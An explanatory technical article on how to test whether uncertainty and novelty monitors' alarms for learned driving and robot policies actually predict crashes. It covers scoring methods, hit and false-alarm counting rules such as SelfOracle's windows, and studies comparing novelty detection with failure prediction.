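# Testing whether an uncertainty monitor's alarms predict crashes in control tasks

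## What is an uncertainty monitor, and what can its alarms be checked against?

An uncertainty monitor is software that runs alongside a learned controller and raises an alarm when the situation looks unfamiliar or the controller's output looks unreliable. Engineers attach monitors to driving networks, drones and robot arms because a neural network normally outputs a command whatever the input. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on images of highways, which still returns a steering angle when the camera shows a dirt track. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm in that case so that a driver can take over or the car can slow down. Recorded runs can help show whether its alarms are related to crashes.

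A simulated car is enough to fix the vocabulary. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a driving simulator from the online-education company Udacity. People drove laps in normal conditions, and a neural network learned to map each image from the car's front camera to the steering angle that the human had chosen. That network is the *policy*, the learned controller that turns observations into actions. One run of the policy, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is a *rollout* or episode. (In the actual experiment the simulator put the car back on the road after each crash, so one recording could hold several. For the definitions it is easier to think of one lap with one outcome.)

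For each camera frame, the monitor computes a *score* that is higher when the scene is less familiar or the policy is less certain. When the score exceeds a fixed *threshold*, the monitor raises an *alarm*. Stocco and Calzana averaged the score over several frames so that one odd image would not trigger an alarm, and set the threshold according to how many false alarms they would accept in normal driving. They then added rain, fog, snow and darkness and recorded every *crash*, meaning each time the car hit something or left the road. A *failure* is any outcome that violates the task's requirements, such as jerky driving, even if the car never crashes.

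### How the scores work

Five kinds of score recur in this literature. One comes from an *ensemble*, which is a set of copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. All the copies receive the same image, and the score is the variance of their outputs. The copies should steer almost alike on a sunny road, but they can disagree in snow because they were not trained on snowy images. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested ensembles in the same simulator and found that five networks did nearly as well as fifty.

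*Monte Carlo dropout* produces a similar spread from a single network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units on each pass during training, and engineers usually disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time. Michelmore and colleagues ran every image through the network 128 times and took the variance of the outputs. They also built a version that chose among 200 narrow bins of steering angle, which allowed a finer measure called mutual information. This is the entropy (spread) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes. It is large when the individual passes are confident but disagree with each other.

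An *autoencoder* is a second network, separate from the one that drives. It compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. After training on sunny laps, the autoencoder should rebuild sunny roads well and a rainy night badly. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for such detectors, that an autoencoder can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well. Grewal and colleagues worry that the autoencoder and the policy are connected only by shared training data. A defect inside the policy doesn't change the score for a given image.

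A *learned dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the difference between the predicted and actual next state. This suits faults such as a loss of grip, where each observation looks normal on its own but the car responds wrongly to the steering. In the version that Mittag and colleagues tested, several models each draw several predictions, and the score is the smallest squared error among them, so a step gets a high score only if no prediction was close. The score is available one time step late because it requires the next observation.

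Some monitors use *distance or density in feature space*, where features are the numbers that summarise an observation. If the training features have mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new observation with features x is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied little, and it works best when the training data form one roughly elliptical cloud. Kernel density estimation doesn't assume that shape. It estimates the density of training points around x, and the monitor uses the negative logarithm of that density. The estimate becomes unreliable when there are many features.

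None of these scores requires recorded crashes to build, which is a large part of their appeal. But because nothing in their construction refers to failure, they need testing to establish any link to it. Robotics also has classifiers that learn directly from successful and failed rollouts, and *ReAP* (2026) compares several monitors of both kinds.

### Why a car is harder to check than an image classifier

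Many of these methods come from image classification, where they are simple to test. The tester takes, say, a thousand labeled photographs and checks whether the uncertainty scores are higher on the ones the classifier got wrong. The classifier's answer on one photograph does not affect which photograph it sees next.

When a policy drives a car, each steering command changes what the camera shows next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how this feedback can increase the number of mistakes made by a policy that imitates an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits. If the steps were independent, a run of T steps would contain Tε mistakes on average. In closed loop, where the policy's own actions affect its later inputs, the expected number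 can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake can take the policy to states the expert never visited and lead to mistakes at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if the steps are independent and can be as high as 10 in closed loop.

Continuous actions such as steering can be worse still. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the system itself damps small disturbances. Their experiments suggest that policies which commit to several actions at a time can avoid this worst case, and they proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid it.

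Compounding errors make it hard to tell whether the unfamiliar observations that raise a monitor's score are a cause of the policy's errors or a result of them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors move the robot into states that are unlikely under the demonstrations, where the policy must act on *out-of-distribution* (OOD) observations, meaning observations that differ from its training data. A score may therefore rise because fog has just rolled in, or because the car has been drifting towards the verge for two seconds. In the second case, the alarm may be accurate but too late.

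The other difficulty is that no single output can be identified as the mistake. Stocco and Calzana point out that the ideal steering angle for a new situation is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, nobody could say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. A car can take the same bend well at different angles and speeds. They therefore define misbehaviour at the level of the whole system, as a violation of the car's requirements caused by the network's output.

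Experiments support that choice. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a driving network on harder simulated routes. Two error measures from the earlier work correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Weighting each error by the network's dropout variance and combining several such measures raised the correlation to 0.69, and using an ensemble in place of dropout raised it to 0.80. This is decent evidence that uncertainty carries some information about driving outcomes, but it comes from ranking whole networks, whereas a monitor has to detect when a particular car is in trouble at a particular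 point on the road.

### Three claims

People who report that a monitor "works" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different record to check it against.

The *novelty claim* is that the alarm marks conditions outside the training data. Checking this claim requires a record of when conditions changed. In a small simulation of a spacecraft landing, Mittag and colleagues introduce one of nine faults, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine control, at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps. They count every later step as one the detector should flag, whether or not the lander crashes.

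The *warning claim* is that an alarm comes early enough before a failure to be useful. Checking this requires a record of when failures occurred. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow written instructions, distinguishes "detection", an alarm at any point in a failed rollout, from "early detection", an alarm no later than the failure. The two can differ because a robot often keeps going after a failure. For one policy in that study, wrong-target failures occurred an average of 6.8 seconds into the run, and placement or insertion failures an average of 15.2 seconds in. If the robot picks up the wrong cup at second seven, an alarm at second ten counts as a detection but comes too late to warn of the failure.

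The *prevention claim* is that acting on the alarm averts the failure. It depends on the fallback as much as on the monitor. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose monitor signals that its object detector has become unreliable. The drone should perhaps land, but landing on a busy road creates a new hazard. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this problem by designing the monitor and fallback together. The controller assumes a limit on perception error, and the monitor predicts when the error will exceed that limit. To support a prevention claim, a tester needs runs in which the alarm triggered a response and comparable runs in which it did not. Runs in *shadow mode*, where the monitor records its alarms without letting them affect the policy, can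 support the warning claim but not the prevention claim.

### Counting hits and false alarms

For the warning claim, every case in the log falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether a crash followed. In an example with nine laps, we represent each lap by the monitor's highest score, counting only scores from before any crash. Four laps ended in a crash, with scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3. Five were safe, with scores of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The alarm threshold is 5.5.

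| | Crash followed | No crash followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 3 true positives (TP) | 1 false positive (FP) |
| **No alarm** | 1 false negative (FN) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that an alarm preceded: TP / (TP + FN), here 3/4 or 0.75. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of safe cases in which the monitor raised an alarm: FP / (FP + TN), here 1/5 or 0.20. Changing the threshold tends to move both rates in the same direction. With a threshold of 2.5, the monitor would catch all four crashes but also raise an alarm on four of the five safe laps.

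The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. The four crash laps and five safe laps form 20 pairs. The crash lap with a score of 9 ranks above all five safe laps, those with scores of 7 and 6 each rank above four, and the one with a score of 3 ranks above one and ties with another. The total is 14.5 out of 20, which gives an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.5 for chance.

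Real logs look similar, with larger numbers. For one driving network and one type of autoencoder, Stocco and Calzana counted 149 true positives, 47 false negatives, 304 false positives and 1,970 true negatives. Recall was 0.76, the false alarm rate 0.134 and the AUROC 0.902. About two in three alarms were false, so *precision* was about 0.33, though this figure depends on how common crashes are. Stocco and Calzana treat each stretch of about three seconds of driving as one case. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts whole episodes, so a single alarm anywhere in a successful run makes that run a false positive. The same monitor would get different rates under the two schemes.

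AUROC figures need the same care. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports a version that counts only early detections and averages recall over false alarm rates from 0 to 0.4, presumably because nobody would run a monitor with a higher rate. A monitor that guesses at random would score 0.2 on this version, rather than the usual 0.5, even if all its alarms came early enough to count. The definition of a positive case matters more. The average of 0.874 for the best detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark can't be compared directly with Stocco and Calzana's 0.902, because the first measures how well a score picks out injected faults and the second measures how well it picks out stretches of driving that led to a crash.

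Confusing the two is a safety problem because people treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety. A driver looks away from the road, or an operator supervises more cars at once, expecting an alarm if one is needed. Evidence for the novelty claim does not justify that reliance. A badly trained policy can drive off the road in ordinary sunshine, where every image looks familiar, and a monitor that recognises fog and snow almost perfectly may give no alarm. Sinha and colleagues note that even a real perception error can be harmless, as when a drone fails to detect a strange bird far away, or disastrous, as when it fails to detect a tree right in front of it. If the monitor raises the same alarm for both, people will see many alarms for harmless errors and may stop responding, even to alarms for dangerous ones.

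## Does flagging unfamiliar situations amount to predicting failure?

Detecting unfamiliar situations predicts failure only if policies tend to fail in unfamiliar situations and succeed in familiar ones. Robots often don't follow this pattern. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning during use, notes that an adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar situation without help, so a human takeover would only disrupt the work. Policies also often fail in familiar situations because an object slips in the gripper, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors add up.

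In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) give examples of success and failure in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. They ran learned policies on a simulated robot arm, on a real one and in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target.

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|
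| **Familiar** | Simulated arm doing household tasks in unchanged scenes: 79% of runs | Push-T with no change from training: 80% of runs |
| **Unfamiliar** | Real arm with new objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background: 85 of 152 runs | Simulated arm with the camera moved: 66% of runs |

The Push-T policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations of a task whose starting positions vary widely, so it could fail without any change in conditions.

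A perfect novelty detector would do badly at predicting failure in two of these tests. Every scene in the real-arm test contained new objects, so the detector would raise an alarm in all 152 runs, catching the 67 failures but also interrupting the 85 successes. In Push-T it would never raise an alarm, so it would miss all of the roughly 160 failures in 200 runs.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

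Researchers on image classifiers worked through this problem some years ago. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that testers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects. They call the set of inputs that a network f gets right its *model scope*:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. *Out-of-model-scope* (OMS) detection means rejecting the inputs outside D_f and accepting the rest. OOD detection rejects unfamiliar inputs regardless of the network's output. Replacing the network with a better one trained on the same data therefore changes the OMS labels but not the OOD labels.

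Flagging unfamiliar inputs differs from predicting failure in two cases. The network generalises to some unfamiliar inputs, and rejecting those makes the system less available without making it safer. The network also gets some inputs wrong even though they resemble the training data, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss these errors.

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where "out of distribution" begins. When they brightened test photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. A tester using OOD labels must decide which steps count as unfamiliar, while one using OMS labels only has to check whether each prediction was right.

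Their experiments used three collections of small images. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 show animals and objects, and SVHN shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

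They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels in place of a real monitor. On the sets with new classes, every alarm coincided with an error, because a network can't correctly classify images from a class it has never learned. Yet the median recall for errors was below 0.93, since the network also misclassified some ordinary test images. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, and precision also dropped because the network still classified many of those images correctly.

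They then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another. The results differed between the two criteria. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing a confidence score, was clearest under the OMS criterion. Someone who chose a monitor from its OOD results could therefore have chosen the wrong one. The comparison gives only p-values, so it is hard to tell how many extra errors the wrong choice would let through.

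Under the OMS view, a monitor is supposed to recognise inputs that the network handles correctly, so its examples of normal inputs shouldn't include training images that the network gets wrong. Removing those images raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but removing the images takes almost no extra work.

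A steering command usually has no single correct value, so testers of control systems have to apply the criterion to the outcome of the run. *EqC* does this by counting failed runs as positive and successful runs as negative, regardless of how unfamiliar the scene was.

### Two uses of the term in aircraft landing

Two papers from 2026 apply the OMS idea to landing an aircraft by camera, but they use the term differently. Both test the vision network on individual images, so neither shows what would happen to an aircraft flying on the network's output.

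*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) keeps the 2022 definition but also classifies monitors by the information they use. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits specified for the system. Its OOD monitor uses only the image, and rejects it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. Its OMS monitor examines the internal features of the network that detects the runway.

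They scored all three on the network's errors. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images. The table gives each result as a share of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the network was wrong on about 21% of those. Since the network was wrong on 20.2% of images overall, rejecting images at random would have worked about as well. The network was wrong on 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejected.

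The OOD monitor looks more useful on corrupted images. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the errors the OOD monitor missed made up only 1.2% of images. But it caught the rest by rejecting about 95% of all foggy images, including most of those the network got right. The OMS monitor rejected 17% of the foggy images, and the network was wrong on nearly half of those, but the monitor missed most of the errors. Dario and colleagues defend the OOD monitor's behaviour as a precaution, arguing that such corruptions are rare enough to make a high rejection rate acceptable. This seems reasonable for an aircraft that rarely encounters fog and has another way to land. They also concede that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

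In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) redefine the term, calling an image out of model scope if the network's internal features lack the task-relevant content its predictions rely on, such as runway edges and markings. They broke the features down into 512 recurring components and trained a simple classifier that checks for 34 of them and reached an AUROC of 0.96.

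The labels behind that figure separate crops containing the runway from crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but not that it can identify images in which the network misplaces a visible one. Valentin and colleagues say that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The network's median error on runway images was 1.9 pixels, so a large share of the images labeled "in scope" probably had errors above two pixels.

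### What a fault label records

Benchmarks that inject faults into control tasks raise the same issue. In the spacecraft benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the labels mark only when a fault began. Five of the nine faults could not have caused a failure, because Mittag and colleagues added them to the recording after the flight. These were sensor noise, missing readings, shuffled readings, shifted readings and delays. The policy never received the altered readings, so the lander followed exactly the same path as in the clean run. A detector can score almost perfectly on these faults, but that score does not show whether they would have impaired the policy's control of the lander.

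The other four faults, a stuck engine control and three changes to the craft's dynamics, act during the flight. The policy responds to them and may crash. But the paper reports only the clean policy's return (total reward), about 230, which counts as solving the task. Without the return under each fault, a reader can't tell whether a fault that the detectors miss is harmless or causes a crash.

The missing measurement is simple to describe. A tester would run the policy live under every fault, from the same starting conditions as the clean runs, and record the drop:

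drop = mean return (or success rate) in clean runs − mean return (or success rate) under the fault

For the five faults added afterwards, this means feeding the altered readings to the policy during the flight. The benchmark can already vary a fault's severity, so the tester could also find the severity at which the policy starts to fail and check whether the detector responds at or below that severity.

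Römer and colleagues report success rates of this kind for their simulated arm:

| Change to the scene or input | Success rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | |
| Object layout | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Lighting | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Background | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Robot's starting position | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Sensor noise | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.06 | 0.73 |

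All seven changes count as unfamiliar, but the policy succeeds far more often under some than under others. Römer and colleagues left the reworded instructions out of their monitor tests because so few of those runs succeeded. Across the other six changes, 49% of runs succeeded.

These rates show how much the two kinds of label can differ. For example, a log might contain 100 unchanged runs and 100 altered ones, and a detector might raise an alarm in every altered run and in no others.

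| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered scene, alarm** | 51 | 49 |
| **Unchanged scene, no alarm** | 21 | 79 |

This detector identifies the fault labels perfectly (AUROC 1), but its AUROC for predicting failure is 0.66. It catches 51 of 72 failures (recall 0.71) and raises false alarms in 49 of 128 successful runs (0.38). A detector with a graded score could predict failure better, but only if its scores also separated failures from successes among the altered runs or among the unchanged ones.

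The average drop under each fault can show whether a monitor reacts more strongly to harmful faults than to harmless ones. To find out whether the monitor can predict which runs will fail, a tester also has to compare the scores of failed and successful runs under the same fault.

### Novelty detectors scored on robot failures

Some recent robotics studies have tested directly whether novelty detectors predict task failure. Römer and colleagues tested two detectors, RND-OE and logpZO. RND-OE trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. Its score is the copying error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations. logpZO learns to map familiar observations to random noise of ordinary size, and gives a high score to observations that map to unusually large values.

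They compared these with a score based on disagreement between two copies of the policy. Each copy produces an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. The score adds up the squared differences between the adjustments the two copies would make, with more weight on later steps. It therefore depends on what the policy is about to do as well as what the robot sees.

The disagreement score raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for RND-OE. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.72 across the three settings, 8 percentage points higher than that of logpZO, the best of the other monitors. In Push-T, where nothing was unfamiliar, the two novelty detectors and two other monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Disagreement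 did better, at 0.64, but still made many errors.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives similar figures for π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded in 40.3% of its runs. Five novelty detectors had balanced accuracies between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks seen in training and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new tasks. In tests on a real robot, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. Novelty evidently carries some information about failure in these settings, though much less than one might expect from near-perfect scores on injected sensor faults.

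A better novelty score might close part of the gap. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced RND-OE, acknowledges that modern policies often handle brief or mild unfamiliarity, so it treats several unfamiliar observations in a row as the warning sign. These are more likely to cause errors that build up until the policy can't recover. It also measures novelty in the features that the policy itself extracts from the image, which should make the score less sensitive to details the policy doesn't use. In the comparison by Römer and colleagues, a single score above the threshold raised an alarm, so the results may understate how well a rule based on persistent novelty can predict failure.

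A monitor may predict failures poorly because it is bad at recognising unfamiliar scenes, or because the policy copes with many of the scenes it correctly flags. A tester could tell which by scoring the monitor twice on the same runs, once against a record of what had changed and once against the outcome. Guérin and colleagues did this for images, but control studies seldom do.

### Why test for novelty at all?

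A good policy rarely fails, and nobody can list all the causes of failure in advance. Agia argues that robots in real settings will inevitably meet conditions their designers didn't foresee, and designed a monitor called Sentinel to detect kinds of failure not known beforehand. Collecting failures on real robots can also be dangerous and expensive. Unfamiliar conditions are much easier to produce, because a tester can move a camera or add noise.

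Work on perception supports the worry about unknown failures, since examples of past failures seem to help a monitor most when future failures look like them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on examples of images in which an object detector had missed a person. On familiar kinds of photograph, the object detector found 84.5% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% with no monitor and about 65% with each of three novelty detectors. Most of the advantage disappeared on drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad weather, where the average was 34.2% with the trained monitor and 32.8% with a nearest-neighbour novelty detector. On sketches, the trained monitor did worse than two of the novelty detectors.

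*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) found the same limitation in choosing alarm thresholds. The researchers tested 24 image monitors on nine kinds of threat, such as blur and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when tuned on examples of the threat being tested, which is unrealistic for a monitor meant to catch unexpected threats. Tuning on the other eight threats was no better overall than tuning on ordinary images alone.

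A tester can use unfamiliar situations to provoke failures without counting novelty itself as failure. Dang and colleagues used unfamiliar images to provoke errors but still scored each monitor on whether the network's prediction was wrong. In a control task, a tester can similarly change the lighting or the grip of the tyres to produce more failures, then score the alarms against the runs that actually failed. If the policy is so reliable that it still almost never fails, a novelty test may be the only one available. Its result can support the claim that the monitor detects unfamiliar situations, but not the claim that its alarms predict failure.

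Novelty can matter to an operator even when nothing goes wrong. Engineers test a landing system for a specified range of positions and weather, and outside that range they have little evidence about how often it fails. A pilot may therefore want to know when the aircraft has left that range, even if the runway detector is still working perfectly. Uncertainty scores can also guide training. When Römer and colleagues used disagreement between policies to choose which demonstrations to collect for a real robot arm, average task success reached 47% after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for the best alternative method.

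## How does a log of rollouts become a set of hits, misses and false alarms?

A log has an uncertainty score for every camera frame but only an occasional crash. To match alarms with crashes, a tester must decide how much driving counts as one case, how long before a crash an alarm has to come, and which frames to leave out. Different choices can produce different results from the same recording.

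In 2019, Stocco and Calzana tested a monitor called SelfOracle on simulated cars and described in unusual detail how they counted hits, misses and false alarms. Driving networks have changed a great deal since then, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the counting rules deal with problems that arise in any log of crashes.

### Labelling a crash in SelfOracle

The test used three driving networks: NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and two publicly available models, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition matched the training data. The others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. After each crash, the simulator put the car back on the road and kept recording. Stocco and Calzana ran the monitors on the recorded images afterwards, so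 no alarm could affect the driving.

They cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds, and counted each window as one case. The last 50 frames before a crash are the *reaction period*, when an alarm comes too late to count. The 30 frames before that are the *anomalous window*, where an alarm is a hit and no alarm is a miss. Earlier windows are *normal windows*, where any alarm is a false alarm. The 60 frames after the crash are the *healing period*, and alarms there don't count either.

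The table shows how the labels fall in an invented recording of 430 frames with a crash at frame 231.

| Frames | Label | An alarm here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1–150 | Five normal windows | False alarm |
| 151–180 | Anomalous window | Hit |
| 181–230 | Reaction period | Nothing |
| 231 | Crash | |
| 232–291 | Healing period | Nothing |
| 292–351 | Two normal windows | False alarm |
| 352–430 | No label | Nothing |

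A crash is a hit if the monitor raises at least one alarm in frames 151 to 180. Otherwise it is a miss, even if an alarm comes at frame 181. The simulator recorded 10 to 12 frames per second, so an alarm that counts as a hit comes roughly four to eight seconds before the crash.

It makes sense to leave the end of the recording unlabelled. A crash might have happened just after the recording stopped, so nobody can tell whether an alarm at frame 400 would have been false.

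### What goes wrong without these rules

Without a reaction period, an alarm one frame before impact would count as a warning. A monitor could get perfect recall by reacting to the wall that fills the image just before the car hits it. The right reaction period depends on the fallback, since automatic braking needs less time than a driver who has to look up and take the wheel.

Stocco and Calzana also tried other reaction periods. They expected longer ones to make prediction much harder, but performance fell only slightly, even about six seconds before the crash. They advise caution about this result because the simulated weather was bad much of the time, so rain alone may have raised the score long before a crash.

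An alarm can also come too early to count as a hit. In the invented recording, an alarm at frame 145, about eight seconds before the crash, counts as a false alarm even if it was a response to the problem that caused the crash. Without a limit on how early an alarm can come, the tester could match any alarm with the next crash, however distant.

The healing period deals with the most serious problem, which is that a crash can itself raise the score. SelfOracle's autoencoders learned to rebuild images taken from a car on the road. Once the car has left the road, the camera may show grass, trees or a rock face, which they rebuild poorly, so the score rises.

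Suppose a monitor gives a score of 1 on every frame until the car leaves the road, then 5 for the next 60 frames, so it never warns before a crash. If the tester represents each run by its highest score and forgets to cut the recording at the crash, every crashed run scores 5 and every safe run scores 1, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

Frames after a crash can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because their high scores count as false alarms if the tester treats those frames as normal driving. If the car crashes again soon afterwards, the same scores can be mistaken for a warning of the second crash. For example, if the second crash comes 100 frames after the first, the anomalous window would cover frames 20 to 49 after the first crash, when the car may have only just started moving again.

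However, leaving out the healing period also excludes some crashes. A crash counts only if its anomalous window begins after the previous healing period has ended, so any crash within 140 frames of the one before is neither a hit nor a miss. Stocco and Calzana's dataset contains 765 crashes, but their results include only 526 anomalous windows, and this rule probably explains most of the difference. The excluded crashes may well be concentrated in the worst weather and on the hardest bends, where a car crashes, restarts and crashes again.

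The paper's best-known result is that SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes, or 405 of those 526. The introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving alongside that figure, but the detailed results give 4.6% at the same threshold.

### The counts for one network

The earlier counts of 149 hits, 47 misses, 304 false alarms and 1,970 correct silences come from DAVE-2's 21 simulations with altered weather or light. The monitor was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a range of likely codes. Stocco and Calzana set its threshold so that about 5% of normal driving should exceed it. The false alarm rate was 4.2% in normal conditions and 13.4% in the altered ones.

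The figure of 304 also depends on how Stocco and Calzana treat consecutive alarms. When several normal windows in a row contain alarms, they count the first and leave out the rest, because they assume the first alarm immediately triggers the fallback and the ones right after it would change nothing.

This rule seems to have removed almost half of the normal windows. On the same DAVE-2 recordings, another autoencoder with a stricter threshold raised no alarms at all, so there were no repeats to leave out, and its results include 4,282 normal windows. The results for the variational autoencoder include only 2,274. If Stocco and Calzana applied the rule as they describe it, the missing 2,008 windows were all repeated false alarms. Counting them would raise the false alarm rate from 13.4% to 54%:

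(304 + 2,008) / 4,282 = 0.54

Both counts are useful to an operator. The 304 separate alarms mean that the monitor would have interrupted a drive about once every 40 seconds in normal windows, and it spent 54% of that driving in a state of alarm. The published 13.4% is harder to interpret because a long series of alarms counts as one case, while every silent window counts separately.

This monitor's AUROC of 0.902 probably depends on the rule too, because a curve that passes through the monitor's recall of 0.76 at a false alarm rate of 0.54 can't have an area greater than 0.87.

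### Scoring single frames

Michelmore and colleagues tried a simpler unit in 2018, using the same simulator. They took 200 random images from their held-out driving data. On each one, they drew a straight line from the car in the direction the network chose to steer, about as far as the car would travel in three seconds. If the line ended off the road, they marked the image as unsafe.

The variance from Monte Carlo dropout did little better than chance at separating unsafe images from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.64. Mutual information, calculated for the network that chose among 200 steering bins, reached 0.77. At the chosen threshold, the mutual information monitor flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

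Scoring each frame separately takes little work and requires no crashes, but it ignores how steering changes what the camera records next. This feedback makes a car harder to check than an image classifier. The network chose a new steering angle about six times a second, so it could still correct a car that briefly pointed towards the verge. Many small errors can also take a car off the road even if none looks unsafe in its own frame.

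### Looking back a fixed time from the crash

Michelmore and colleagues also let the networks drive until they crashed. They then compared the uncertainty one to six seconds before each crash with the uncertainty the same number of seconds before moments of normal driving. Each reading covered a quarter of a second on either side of the chosen time. Three seconds worked best for mutual information. At the chosen threshold, the monitor caught 73% of crashes and gave false alarms in 28% of the normal cases. They chose the three seconds and the threshold using the same data that produced these rates, so the monitor would probably do somewhat worse on new crashes.

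A fixed horizon is easy to understand, but a tester who looks only at the three-second mark could miss a warning that comes earlier or later. In the first five crashes, mutual information reached its clearest peak 3.0, 5.2, 2.7, 1.2 and 4.5 seconds before impact.

Recording the first time the score passed the threshold avoids this problem, but the score may have passed it by chance. In the same five crashes, the first crossing came 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact, but the score was also above the threshold in 28% of normal cases. If readings one second apart were independent, the chance of at least one high reading in any seven seconds of normal driving would be 1 − 0.72⁷, or about 90%. Real readings are related to their neighbours, so the true chance is probably lower. Even so, the early crossings mean little unless the tester also looks for crossings over equally long stretches of normal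 driving.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used a looser horizon, checking whether a catastrophe came *within* a set number of steps, either 1 or 10. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which they run and jump through levels and can fall into lava. The researchers trained groups of five agents by trial and error on 10 to 200 levels, then tested them on 1,000 new ones. Each agent estimated its future reward at every step, and the monitor's score combined the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates.

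Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than within ten steps. The standard deviation, which measures how much the agents disagree, clearly improved one-step predictions for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less at longer horizons or with more training levels.

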